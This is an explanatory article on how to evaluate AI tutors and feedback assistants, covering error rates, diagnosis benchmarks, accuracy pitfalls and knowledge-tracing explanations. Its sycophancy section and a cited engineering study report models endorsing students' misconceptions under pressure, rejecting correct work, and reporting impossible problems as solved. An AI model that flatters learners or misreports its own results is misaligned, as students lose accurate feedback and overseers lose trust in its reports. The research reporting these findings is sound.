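# Evaluating AI tutors and feedback assistants: what counts as reliable, safe and helpful

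## What a feedback assistant is and what can be asked of it

A feedback assistant is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to comment on a student's work or tutor the student in conversation. Schools, universities and learning platforms use these assistants for essays, programming exercises and mathematics homework. Educational researchers define feedback as information that helps a learner move from their present performance towards a goal. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) notes that feedback ranges from a tick beside an answer to written guidance. With an LLM, a student can now receive a paragraph of written feedback seconds after handing in work, often before any teacher has read it.

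Institutions that buy or permit a feedback assistant want to know whether it is reliable, safe and helpful. Each of those words covers several properties, and a product can have some without the others. People can easily mistake evidence about one property for evidence about another, so the words need careful definition before any discussion of measurements.

### The parts of an assistant

An LLM is a program that produces replies in ordinary language, which it learns to do from large amounts of text rather than from rules written by its developers. In pre-training, developers run text through a network of simple processing units and adjust the connections between the units when the output is wrong. In post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer or, in subjects such as mathematics, outputs that a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both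 stages and two remaining weaknesses. LLMs still sometimes present false statements as fact, known as hallucinations, and they can give different outputs for identical inputs. By 2025 some LLMs had also solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, so primary school arithmetic is unlikely to be what makes tutoring difficult for them.

The report also distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combine models with a chat window, filters and web access. A feedback assistant is a system that usually includes, besides the model, instructions from the developer, a reference solution or some course material, and a record of the student's work.

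*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a tutor with all of these parts. It taught adults to write equations for the length of a fence. The model was Gemini 3.5 Flash. The instructions were to withhold the answer and guide the learner to it with questions. The reference material was the correct equation and an explanation written beforehand, and the record was the learner's own equation and the chat so far. Ordinary software around the model set the limits by having the tutor state and explain the answer after six replies without a correct equation.

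One learner had to find an equation for a rectangular yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate, and wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked about the same yard without a gate, and the learner wrote 2x + 2y = 500. The learner then removed a whole side to make room for the gate, so the tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side. This time the learner gave the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. No person checked the tutor's messages before the learner saw them.

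A fault in any part of a feedback assistant can make its feedback worse. A capable model may mark a correct student wrong if the answer key is mistaken. If its instructions are loose, it may give the solution away at once, and without a record of the student's attempt it can only comment on the problem in general. The supporting material matters even when the model is good. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which programming hints improved once researchers gave the model failing test cases and a repaired program. Two products built on the same LLM can therefore behave quite differently.

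### How older tutoring systems differ

Computers gave students individual feedback long before LLMs. Intelligent tutoring systems follow a student through a problem and respond to each step, and *FITS* described one for adding fractions in 1991. The designers of these systems either wrote the feedback in advance or fixed the procedure that would compute it. To write feedback in advance, an expert thinks of the mistakes students are likely to make and attaches a hint to each. Early estimates were that one hour of instruction took 200 or 300 hours to develop, and tools that need no programming later reduced this to between 50 and 100.

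Another kind computes its hints from the work of earlier students. The Hint Factory, which Tithi and colleagues trace through two decades of research, starts from a map of past solutions. Each point on the map is a stage some student reached, and each line is a step someone took from it. An algorithm works out which steps most reliably led to a finished solution. When a new student asks for help at a stage already on the map, the system shows the best next step. On logic proofs this gave a correct hint more than 80% of the time. It works less well for programming, where even a simple exercise has so many possible solutions that a student may well be at a stage no earlier student reached.

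An LLM can produce a hint from the problem and the student's attempt, without a map or a list of expected mistakes. Tithi and colleagues also report a 2025 test on logic proofs in which 75% of LLM hints were accurate. The hints were clear but weak in explaining why a step was right. The two percentages come from different tests, so they do not rank the methods. When an older tutor meets an unfamiliar step, it may have no hint to offer, and the student can see that. An LLM still produces a fluent hint, and a student who needed help is badly placed to notice if it is wrong.

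A school could in principle read every hint that experts had written into an older tutor, but nobody can read every reply an LLM might produce. Evidence about an LLM-based assistant therefore always comes from a sample.

### One sum and four replies

Suppose a pupil writes 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7. She has added the top numbers and the bottom numbers, as if a fraction were two separate whole numbers. The correct method is to turn both fractions into twelfths, which gives 4/12 + 3/12 = 7/12.

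This mistake is very common. In *A componential view of children's difficulties in learning fractions*, Gabriel, Coché and colleagues (2013) tested 439 Belgian pupils and use this sum as their example of the error. When the denominators differed, 62% of fourth-graders and 22% of sixth-graders made it. The fourth-graders' schools don't teach the method until the following year.

Here are four invented replies that an assistant might give. In the table, "diagnosis" means the assistant's judgement of whether the work is right and, if not, where and why it goes wrong.

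| Reply | Truth | Diagnosis | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: "Well done, that's correct." | False | Misses the error | None, and the pupil now has a reason to repeat the mistake |
| Worked solution: "The answer is 7/12", with every step shown | True | Implies that 2/7 is wrong, but not where or why | Shows the method and leaves the pupil nothing to do |
| Size question: "Is 2/7 larger or smaller than 1/3?" | States nothing false | Points at the flaw without naming it | Leaves the work to the pupil, provided she can compare the fractions |
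| False correction: "Not quite. The answer is 2/12." | Partly false | Right that 2/7 is wrong, silent on why | Replaces one wrong answer with another |

The false correction is the awkward case to score. A scorer who records only whether the assistant noticed the error will mark it as a success, but one who checks the final number will mark it as a failure. The assistant found the right denominator but didn't convert the numerators, and its answer of 2/12 is further from 7/12 than the pupil's own answer was.

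The size question relies on 2/7 being smaller than 1/3, although the pupil began with 1/3 and added something to it. Wiese, Patel and Koedinger (2016), in *Benefits for Grounded Feedback over Correctness in a Fraction Addition Tutor*, built an older-style tutor on the same idea. It drew each fraction as a bar, so that a sum of this kind came out visibly too short, whereas a comparison tutor only coloured entries green or red. It is less certain that a question in plain numerals works as well. In an earlier experiment they describe, fifth-graders judging whether fraction sums were true or false scored 21% with numerals alone and 79% with pictures alone. Gabriel and colleagues found that pupils picked the larger of two fractions with no number in common only 65% of the time. A pupil who thinks 2/7 is larger because 2 and 7 are bigger than 1 and 3 will answer the question wrongly and see no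 conflict, though a good tutor could use her answer to decide what to try next.

So the best response in the table depends on the pupil. For a pupil who knows about common denominators and was careless, the size question is probably the best of the four. A fourth-grader who has never learned the method might realize from that question that something is wrong but not know how to fix it, so there are good reasons to give her the worked solution.

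### Reliable, helpful and safe

Reliability is whether a reader can depend on what a reply states. Its simplest part is correctness, about both the subject and the student's work. Praise for the wrong answer 2/7 is incorrect about both. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the data or model output it claims to explain. If the pupil's record shows three correct sums out of ten, the comment "you usually get these right" is unfaithful, even if everything the reply says about fractions is correct. An assistant is consistent if it gives the same work the same judgement on a different day or when a different pupil hands it in. Consistency is worth little alone, because an assistant that praised 2/7 every time would be consistent but wrong.

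A reply can be helpful in two ways. It can suit the pupil and move her on at the time, a quality that researchers who score tutoring replies have split into as many as eight parts. It can also lead to learning, which shows only in unaided performance, meaning what she can do later without the assistant. A worked solution gets the exercise finished, but someone has to test the pupil to find out whether she can add 2/5 and 1/3 by herself next week.

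Safety is the broadest of the three terms, and England has national safety standards for AI products in schools. The most familiar concern is harmful content, such as sexual or violent material, and none of the four replies contains any. Safety also includes safeguarding, the school's duty to notice and act on signs that a child is at risk. If our pupil typed, between two sums, that she was frightened to go home, a cheerful reply about denominators would be a serious safeguarding failure, even though it contained nothing offensive. Harm to learning is slower and harder to see, because each reply may be true, courteous and free of anything a filter would catch. One worked solution does no damage, but a pupil who gets one for every sum, all term, may hand over the thinking the exercises were meant to train. Researchers call this cognitive offloading.

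### Three tools for measuring

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. For our example, it might hold several hundred wrong fraction sums, each with the right answer and a note of the mistake behind it. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dean of LLM Tutors*, compared ten LLMs this way, scoring 200 pieces of feedback from each on sixteen dimensions, three of which were types of hallucination. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, but their cases may not resemble real classroom work. Qian and colleagues, for example, had an LLM write student assignments imitating real ones, because the originals were private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in use, and adds that some models' training data already contained the test questions.

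A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance, which tends to even out differences in ability or motivation between the groups, so a later difference in results can be attributed to the condition. Asher and colleagues assigned 400 adults to four kinds of feedback on their fence equations: the correct answer alone, a general explanation, an explanation of the learner's own error, or the questioning tutor. On test questions close to the practice problems, the questioning group scored 0.24 standard deviations above the two groups that read explanations. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and 0.24 is a modest gain.) The questioning group also spent about 13 minutes on the session, while the others spent about 7, so we cannot tell from this trial whether the questions or the extra time produced the gain. The test came at the end of the same session, so we also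 don't know how much anyone remembered a month later.

Many qualities of a reply have no answer key, and researchers have to ask people to judge them. If the judges disagree, their scores mean little. Simple percentage agreement flatters them, though, because two people who approve of nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

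A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two teachers each call 90 of the same 100 replies helpful, and they agree on 88 of the 100. If each had picked 90 at random, they would have agreed on about 82, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.33. McHugh, in a guide to the statistic for health researchers, treats anything below 0.60 as inadequate. She also warns that kappa's correction for chance assumes a good deal of guessing, which trained judges may not do, and advises researchers to report the percentage of agreement as well. The three people who labelled feedback for Qian and colleagues reached a respectable 0.77 on a version of kappa for more than two judges, but that figure rests on only sixteen pieces of feedback. They then divided up the rest, and each labelled a share alone.

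## Correct feedback on facts and on the student's work

Suppose a second pupil adds 1/3 and 1/4 by turning both into twenty-fourths, and writes 14/24. The assistant replies, "Not quite. The answer is 7/12." The pupil was right, because 14/24 equals 7/12. Anyone who checked only the assistant's second sentence against the answer key would miss the mistake, since the sum does come to 7/12. If the teacher wanted the fraction in lowest terms, the assistant should have asked for that.

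People who call feedback accurate may mean that what it says about the subject, such as fractions or statistics, is true. They may also mean that the assistant has correctly diagnosed the student's work. Someone can check the facts against a textbook, but they have to read what the student wrote to check the diagnosis.

### Errors in 2,389 pieces of feedback

In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (2025), Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch counted the errors in GPT-4's feedback to real students. In January 2024, 70 students on an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took an online mock exam of 38 tasks. For each answer, the exam platform sent GPT-4 the task, the student's answer, the marking guidelines and the lecturers' solution. The author who grades the course's real exam then read all 2,389 pieces of feedback and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester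 student. A co-author checked the flagged pieces. They found at least one error in 167 of the 2,389 pieces (7.0%). The co-author did not reread the unflagged pieces, so the count omits any error that the first reader missed.

More than half of the errors came from four mistakes that GPT-4 made repeatedly. In 34 replies to a task on the quartiles of a newly introduced table (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data), GPT-4 used the data from the start of the exercise instead. In 30 replies it treated a variable that recorded only whether a household had children as the number of children. In 14 it printed the lecturers' short formula for chi-squared, a measure of association between two variables, next to an explanation of a different, longer method. In ten cases students correctly wrote that vacation spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income,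 and GPT-4 marked them wrong on the grounds that the figure should be 30 cents. The lecturers' solution gave the amount in cents.

The 7% includes both wrong diagnoses, such as the cents mistake, and false statements about the data, such as the one about children. GPT-4 had the information it needed in all four cases. The lecturers' solutions did not prevent these errors and very probably caused the one about cents.

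A student who wrote 0.3021 euros will probably notice that 30 cents is the same amount and be annoyed. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about errors that a beginner cannot spot. In eight replies, for example, GPT-4 gave misleading accounts of ordinal variables, whose values have an order, and confused them with nominal ones, whose values have none. These explanations were as fluent as the correct ones. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of respondents rated the platform's feedback as rather or very useful.

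The exam took place almost three years ago, with a version of GPT-4 that is now far behind the leading models, so 7% is a poor estimate for a product on sale today. The rate can be much lower. A trial of Google's LearnLM tutor, described later, recorded five factual errors in total. But some of the Munich mistakes depend on how a platform puts its material together, so a school can't assume that a newer model will fix them.

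### What a 7% rate means for one student

A rate per item tells a developer how often the product fails. A student who uses it all term wants to know how likely they are to meet an error at all. If each item has a probability p of containing an error, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in n items is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 7% per item, the chance of at least one error in 20 items is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%. Over the 38 tasks of the Munich exam, it would be 94%. To keep the chance below 5% over 20 items, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 390.

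GPT-4's errors depended on whether the student's answer was right, though. It made 137 of the 167 errors in feedback on wrong answers and the other 30 in feedback on right ones. The exam had slightly more wrong answers than right ones, so the error rates were about 11% for wrong answers and 2.6% for right ones. The students who most need feedback therefore get the least reliable feedback. At those rates, a student who gets 20 answers wrong has a 90% chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 41% for a student who gets 20 right.

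Errors also clustered by task. Replies to 13 of the 38 tasks contained no errors, while replies to two others contained at least 64 in total. A lecturer who read a few replies to each task before the exam would very likely have noticed the problems with those two. This check works for a fixed exam, but in open conversation students bring their own problems, which a lecturer can't check in advance.

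### What wrong feedback does to learners

The main experiment on whether wrong feedback harms learning is *When LLMs Hallucinate*, which Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented at the Learning @ Scale conference in 2025. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and everyone worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received LLM feedback without errors, another received feedback that was wrong half of the time, a third received feedback with an error in every item, and a control group received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking learners the same questions before and after each lesson.

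Steinbach and colleagues found that learners gained more than the control group when their feedback was always correct or always wrong, but not significantly more when it contained errors in half of the items. Learners whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent longer on the tasks than the control group. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

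This should give little reassurance to anyone running a feedback assistant. A learner who gets only wrong replies soon has reason to distrust them all, but a learner who gets wrong replies half the time has to judge each one. That may be why the half-wrong group did less well, although the experiment did not test this. Users of an assistant that is wrong 7% of the time have good reason to stop checking its replies. None of the conditions came close to that error rate, and the researchers leave long-term effects to future work.

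Learners who already knew more mathematics were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of LLM feedback in statistics teaching, cites earlier research in which feedback that called a wrong answer correct had negative effects on students, because they find such errors harder to detect. A student has more reason to recheck an answer marked wrong than one marked correct. Evaluations should therefore report wrong answers marked correct separately from correct answers marked wrong.

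### Standard, unusual and wrong steps

Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, did this for propositional logic, the study of how statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if" follow from one another. A student starts from given statements and applies one rule at a time until they reach the conclusion. There are only fifteen rules, so a computer can work out every valid step from any point in a proof. The researchers built such a map for each of 32 problems from a university logic tutor, much like the maps of past solutions in older tutoring systems but complete. With it they could sort any step into one of three kinds:

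- An optimal step is valid and brings the proof one step closer to the conclusion.
- A valid alternative follows from the rules but does not shorten the remaining proof.
- An incorrect step does not follow, or the student has justified it with the wrong rule or the wrong earlier statements.

They took 516 half-finished proofs from the tutor's records and had seven LLMs play the student, each writing a next step and its reasoning. The models then commented on the steps in three roles. The "peer" received only the best next step. The "teacher" also received the rule and the earlier statements behind that step, and the "judge" received all of this plus the peer's feedback. This produced 516 × 7 × 3 = 10,836 pairs of solution and feedback.

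For optimal steps the results were nearly perfect. The researchers scored each kind of step with F1, which combines the share of such steps that a model found with the share of its labels that were right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of steps of a given type that a model found, and precision is the share of its labels that were right. F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on optimal steps. The table gives the results for the other steps, with F1 as a range across the three amounts of context.

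| Model | F1, valid alternatives | F1, incorrect steps | Valid alternatives rejected | Incorrect steps approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49–0.57 | 0.40–0.42 | 38.6% | 28.7% |
| o3 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.38–0.40 | 40.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.70–0.73 | 0.04–0.09 | 12.8% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.09–0.19 | 17.1% | 68.6% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.42–0.58 | 0.07–0.12 | 54.7% | 28.3% |
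| Mistral Large | 0.47–0.58 | 0.09–0.15 | 26.3% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (fewer than 50 cases) | 0.00–0.17 | 0.45–0.55 | 91.1% | 6.5% |

Gemini and DeepSeek scored well on valid alternative steps mainly because they accepted most suboptimal steps, including about 70% of the incorrect ones. Llama rejected nearly every step that departed from the expected path. GPT-4.1 and o3 made both kinds of mistake at moderate rates. No model was good at telling an unusual but valid step from a wrong one, which is what a student taking an unfamiliar path most needs from a tutor.

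More context barely improved these scores. It accounted for less than 1% of their variation, while the choice of model accounted for over 95%. Qwen's score on valid alternatives fell from 0.58 to 0.42 when it was given the full derivation. Two human raters read a sample of the feedback and found that the teacher and judge versions identified errors better than the peer version, but often steered students with valid alternatives back to the supplied solution.

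In one case the student derived "G and B" from "it is not true that both not-G and B hold". If G means that a shop is open and B that its lights are on, the premise rules out only a closed shop with its lights on. It allows an open shop with its lights off, so the student's step is invalid. The peer version praised the student for applying double negation. The judge version, which had the correct derivation, called the step a good attempt and suggested trying another rule first, so the student still didn't learn that the step was invalid.

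The number 10,836 works out only if each model commented on steps it had produced itself. A model that has just made a mistake in reasoning may well accept the same mistake again, and a real student's mistakes need not be ones the model would make. The rates of wrongful approval could therefore be higher than they would be in a classroom. The wrongful rejections are harder to explain this way, because the models were rejecting steps they had proposed themselves. Yasir and colleagues would leave the diagnosis to a program that uses the map and have the LLM put it into words. This is sensible where somebody can build the map, but nobody can build one for essays.

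### How a good accuracy figure can mislead

This example uses invented figures to show how these error rates affect a class. Suppose 100 students each hand in a solution, and 50 solutions follow the standard method, 20 are valid but unusual, and 30 are wrong. The assistant responds as follows.

| Solution | Number | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Valid but unusual | 20 | 12 | 8 |
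| Wrong | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The assistant judges 82 of the 100 solutions correctly, so it could be advertised as 82% accurate. But 9 of the 30 solutions it rejects are correct, so a student who is told their work is wrong has a 30% chance of having been right. Eight of those 9 are unusual solutions. The assistant rejects 40% of the correct solutions that are unusual and 2% of those that are standard. It also accepts 9 of the 30 wrong solutions, and those students go away believing that they have understood.

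The same assistant would look better in a stronger class. If 80 students used the standard method, 15 used an unusual one and only 5 were wrong, its accuracy would rise to about 91%. However, it would reject about 11 solutions, and more than two-thirds of those rejections would be undeserved. Its error rate on each kind of work would be unchanged, and overall accuracy would rise only because more of the work is easy to judge. A buyer needs the separate rates to see that.

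A tutor that wrongly rejects a correct answer can also lead the student to abandon it. *DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) includes a conversation between a student and SocraticLM, an LLM trained to tutor by asking questions. The student had to find the price, including 8% tax, of printing and binding ten copies of a 400-page manuscript, and correctly answered $270. The tutor replied that this seemed to be the cost before tax, so the student changed the answer to $250, the actual pre-tax cost. Several exchanges later the student returned to $270, and the tutor questioned it again before accepting it. In another conversation, the same tutor accepted an answer that contained an arithmetic mistake.

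A pupil can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied 20,964 answers that pupils gave, with explanations, on the mathematics platform Eedi. One question was (−8) − (−5). A pupil might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be −3 because the question contains negative numbers. That answer is correct, but the same reasoning would also make (−5) − (−8) negative, when the answer is 3.

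Expert raters found flawed reasoning behind a right answer in only about 2% of the responses. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall in the study, caught 84% of the 61 such cases in a test set and recognised sound reasoning 94% of the time. At the 2% rate, it would raise about four false alarms for every real misconception it caught, because sound answers are so much more common.

*The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested a gentler approach to the same problem, in which the model could also reply that an answer needed clarification. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70.5% of the hidden misconceptions outright and marked another 18.0% for clarification, but it still wrongly flagged 8.9% of the pupils whose reasoning was sound. This seems the better design, because a follow-up question does less harm to a pupil than a false accusation. Question writers can also help by choosing numbers that expose common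 mistakes. Imran and Bulathwela traced 71% of the cases to two questions in which a common mistake still gave the right answer because of the numbers used.

### From solving a problem to diagnosing work on it

The best current models solve nearly every introductory problem that a student is likely to bring them. It is tempting to conclude that they can also judge a student's attempt. The argument runs like this:

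1. The model can solve the problem.
2. When a student hands in work, the model therefore has a correct solution to compare it with.
3. The comparison shows whether the work is right and, if not, where it first goes wrong.
4. The model's reply reports what the comparison shows.
5. So the model can diagnose work on any problem that it can solve.

*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen LLMs on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of them and the weakest model 64.5%. The researchers then gave the models typed solutions, each with one planted error, and asked whether the work was correct. The error was either a sign error that made every later figure wrong or a swap of the labels for bars under tension and bars under compression. Every model spotted the error and named the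 right step in at least 90% of the solutions. The weakest solver did so for 91.4% of the sign errors, so a model can find a single mistake in a typed solution even when it often gets such problems wrong itself.

However, the solutions came in numbered steps that followed the textbook method, and the planted error was nearly always in the first or second step, so a model could partly predict where it was. Real students skip steps, photograph their handwriting and make several mistakes at once. Apostolakis and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit.

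The model may not have a solution to compare with the student's work, because a model that can solve a problem does not necessarily do so before it replies. To address this, *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024) proposed a separate checking stage, in which an LLM describes the student's first error and passes the description to the model that writes the reply. Pal and colleagues trace the problem to training. The people or models that write example replies for tutors can usually see the right answer, so a tutor trained on those examples learns to correct students confidently but has to do so without the answer. Supplying the answer does not fully solve the problem. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate students' errors even with a reference solution, and the Munich platform supplied one every time.

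The claim about comparison does not hold in the cases already described. A valid but unusual proof can differ from the model's solution, and a student can give the same answer as the model, −3, without understanding it. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an LLM sometimes gave students lower marks because their approach differed from the instructor's. Comparison is sound only when there is one good way to do the exercise.

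*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) tested the link between solving and judging directly. GPT-4 and GPT-5 solved problems and, separately, looked for the first error in somebody else's solution. On the harder of two problem sets, GPT-5 judged 70.5% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself and 24.6% when it had not. Much of this difference could arise because easy problems probably come with more flawless solutions, which both models judged far more accurately than flawed ones, so the result may not be strong support for the argument.

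The very low scores on flawed solutions, between 5% and 10%, should also be read with caution. In one example, the solution stated that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, when the reverse is true. GPT-4 identified this mistake, but the benchmark scored its answer as a failure because it labelled the step as 3, while the answer key, where numbering starts from zero, had it as step 2.

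The reply also does not always report what the comparison shows. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. The paper tested fourteen models on engineering problems, some of which contained a flaw that made them impossible. Models that solved more of the valid problems tended to reject more of the flawed ones, but among five models that solved between 13 and 19 of 25 valid problems, the number of flawed problems rejected ranged from 3 to 28 out of 30.

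Newer models have closed part of the gap. *TutorGym* (2025) tested four LLMs from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none recognised even half of the students' incorrect steps. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) used an automatic judge to score four much newer commercial models on real tutoring conversations. These models detected a mistake 91.5% to 100% of the time but located it only 72.5% to 78% of the time. (MRBench, a benchmark described later, also scores detection and location separately.) The two tests differ too much to show a trend, but detecting an error in tidy work no longer appears to be the main difficulty.

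Neither Yasir and colleagues' study nor the truss benchmark shows how the latest models respond when a student reaches a valid solution by an unusual method. Yasir and colleagues tested only models from before 2026, and the correct solutions in the truss benchmark follow the standard procedure.

Schools have reason not to trust an AI judgement in a doubtful case just because several models agree on it. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of school mathematics tutoring, models often agreed with one another about why a student was struggling, but differed from human judgement in the same ways. They also tended to diagnose a difficulty when the conversation contained no evidence of one. The trained experts agreed only modestly among themselves, so there may be no definitive answers to check such diagnoses against.

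### Agreeing with the student

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when the facts do not warrant it. It likely results from post-training on people's preferences, because people tend to like agreement. In tutoring, it leads an assistant to approve wrong work that it could have diagnosed correctly. Sycophancy can't be the only cause of wrongful approval, because several models in the logic benchmark approved most of the incorrect steps even though nobody pressured them.

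*Check My Work?* (2025), an early study, found that students' suggestions had a modest effect on models' answers. GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had suggested on 6% of questions. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, changed by up to 15% depending on whether the student mentioned the right answer or a wrong one.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how AI tutors respond when a student persists in a misconception. They wrote short conversations in six subjects, from mathematics to biology, in which the student states a misconception, the tutor responds, the student presses the point and the tutor responds again. Students pressed the point in one of three ways: they cited an authority, such as their lecture notes, asked the tutor not to tell them that they were wrong, or defended the mistake with irrelevant advanced jargon,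 for instance by bringing relativity into a beginner's question about motion.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their final replies, but the kinds of pressure that most affected them differed. GPT-5.2's rate was highest when students asked to be spared (18.1%) and lowest when they used jargon (7.7%). Claude's rate was 17.9% with jargon and 8.9% with pleas. Both models were also susceptible to appeals to authority, at 16.8% for GPT-5.2 and 15.3% for Claude. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude's rate with jargon was highest when the student sounded tentative (27.0%), which suggests that it was not simply responding to assertiveness.

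The real rate may well be higher. Two LLMs scored each reply first, and the authors decided the cases where the two disagreed. They also reread 98 replies on which the LLMs had agreed, and judged 10 to be sycophantic after all. If that sample is typical, the overall rate is nearer 23%. However, the authors scored only the final reply, so their figure doesn't show how many of these tutors had corrected the student properly before the pressure began.

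Some of this may be good teaching, since lecture notes may use a convention that the tutor ought to respect, and a blunt correction can discourage a struggling student. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points and count a reply as sycophantic only if it confirms the misconception or substantially blurs it. This criterion is reasonable but hard to apply to replies that are warm, hedged and half right, and the LLM scorers tended to disagree about such replies.

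Students can also press an assistant to reject correct work. Apostolakis and colleagues gave their thirteen models a correct truss solution along with a message from a student who was sure it was wrong. The student said that friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different result, and that being told the work looked right would not help. Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution on only 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself. The figure was 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a model that anyone can download.

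Models that solved more problems were not reliably better at confirming correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, second only to GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed the correct work only 78.0% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and confirmed the correct work 92.5% of the time. The researchers did not ask a neutral question about the same correct solutions, so some of these rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault rather than from the student's insistence.

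In a survey in the same paper, 84% of students on a Boston University course in this subject agreed at the end of the semester that they could tell whether an AI-generated solution was correct. A student who is sure that a correct solution is wrong cannot tell, at least for that problem, and has to depend on the assistant to keep saying that the solution is correct.

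## Explanations drawn from a student's own data

A student can reread a piece of work when feedback on it seems wrong. Many learning platforms also generate comments based on weeks of work, for example that a student is weak at adding fractions. To check such a comment, she would need the record of her answers and the calculation that produced the comment, but she usually sees neither.

### From a log of answers to an estimate of skill

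A learning platform keeps a log of who answered which question, when, and whether the answer was right. Some logs also record hints. Methods that use the log to predict how a student will do next go by the name of knowledge tracing. Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) compared three of them in *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*

In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and the estimate p is the probability that she has. A right answer may be a lucky guess and a wrong one a slip, so the method allows for both. After a right answer, p becomes

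p × (1 − slip) / [p × (1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess]

and then rises a little to allow for what she learned from the question. Suppose p starts at 0.50, with a 10% chance of a slip, a 20% chance of a guess and a 10% chance of learning the skill from one question. One right answer takes the estimate to 0.84, while one wrong answer takes it to 0.20. Early estimates can therefore swing a long way on very little evidence.

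Performance factors analysis counts a student's past successes and failures on a skill, gives each count a weight, and converts the total into the probability that the student will get the next question right. Deep knowledge tracing also predicts future answers, by feeding the whole sequence of past answers to a neural network, but it doesn't produce a separate estimate of the student's skill.

Other models use data on students' behaviour as well as their right and wrong answers. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, used thirteen features, including response time, earlier attempts at the skill and time since the last practice. They explained the predictions with Shapley values (often called SHAP), which give each feature a share of the difference between one student's prediction and the average prediction. That share is the feature's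 average effect on the prediction across all possible combinations of the other features.

A dashboard displays the results as bars or curves. To put them into words, the platform sends an LLM the estimate, the contributions and a description of each feature. The LLM can misinterpret even the estimate itself. Given 0.43, for example, it might tell a pupil "You know 43% of fractions". In Bayesian knowledge tracing, 0.43 is the chance that she has mastered the skill, and in performance factors analysis it is the chance that she gets the next question right.

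### One estimate and three explanations

Suppose a platform gives our first pupil, who wrote 2/7, a 0.43 chance of getting her next fraction sum right. The figures are invented. The platform starts with the average for all pupils and adjusts it using her own record, adding 0.05 for the number of attempts and subtracting 0.18 for recent errors and 0.04 for hints.

0.60 + 0.05 − 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.43

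| Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "Your estimated chance of getting the next sum right is 43%. The average is 60%. Your attempts add 5 points, your recent errors take off 18 and your hints take off 4." | Faithful |
| "Your estimated chance is 43%. The average is 60%. Your attempts add 5 points, your recent errors take off 8 and your hints take off 4." | Misstates a number |
| "Your estimated chance is 43%. The average is 60%. Your attempts add 5 points, your recent errors take off 18 because you rushed, and your hints take off 4." | Right numbers, unsupported cause |

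A simple program can catch the misstated number, because 60 + 5 − 8 − 4 is 53. It would miss the unsupported claim "you rushed", because the calculation doesn't measure speed. Response times would not prove the claim either, since a pupil may answer quickly because she is confident in a wrong method. If she believes she rushed, she will probably slow down but still add the top and bottom numbers.

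Even the faithful explanation is only as good as what lies behind it. Anyone who relies on an explanation of this kind has four things to ask:

- Are the data right? Her brother may have answered some of the questions on her account.
- Is the estimate right? She may do much better, or worse, on paper next week.
- Does the text match the estimate? This is the question of faithfulness.
- Does the advice follow? "Use fewer hints" might raise the number without teaching her anything, because the −4 points record only that pupils who take hints tend to get the next question wrong.

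### Errors in the data and in the estimate

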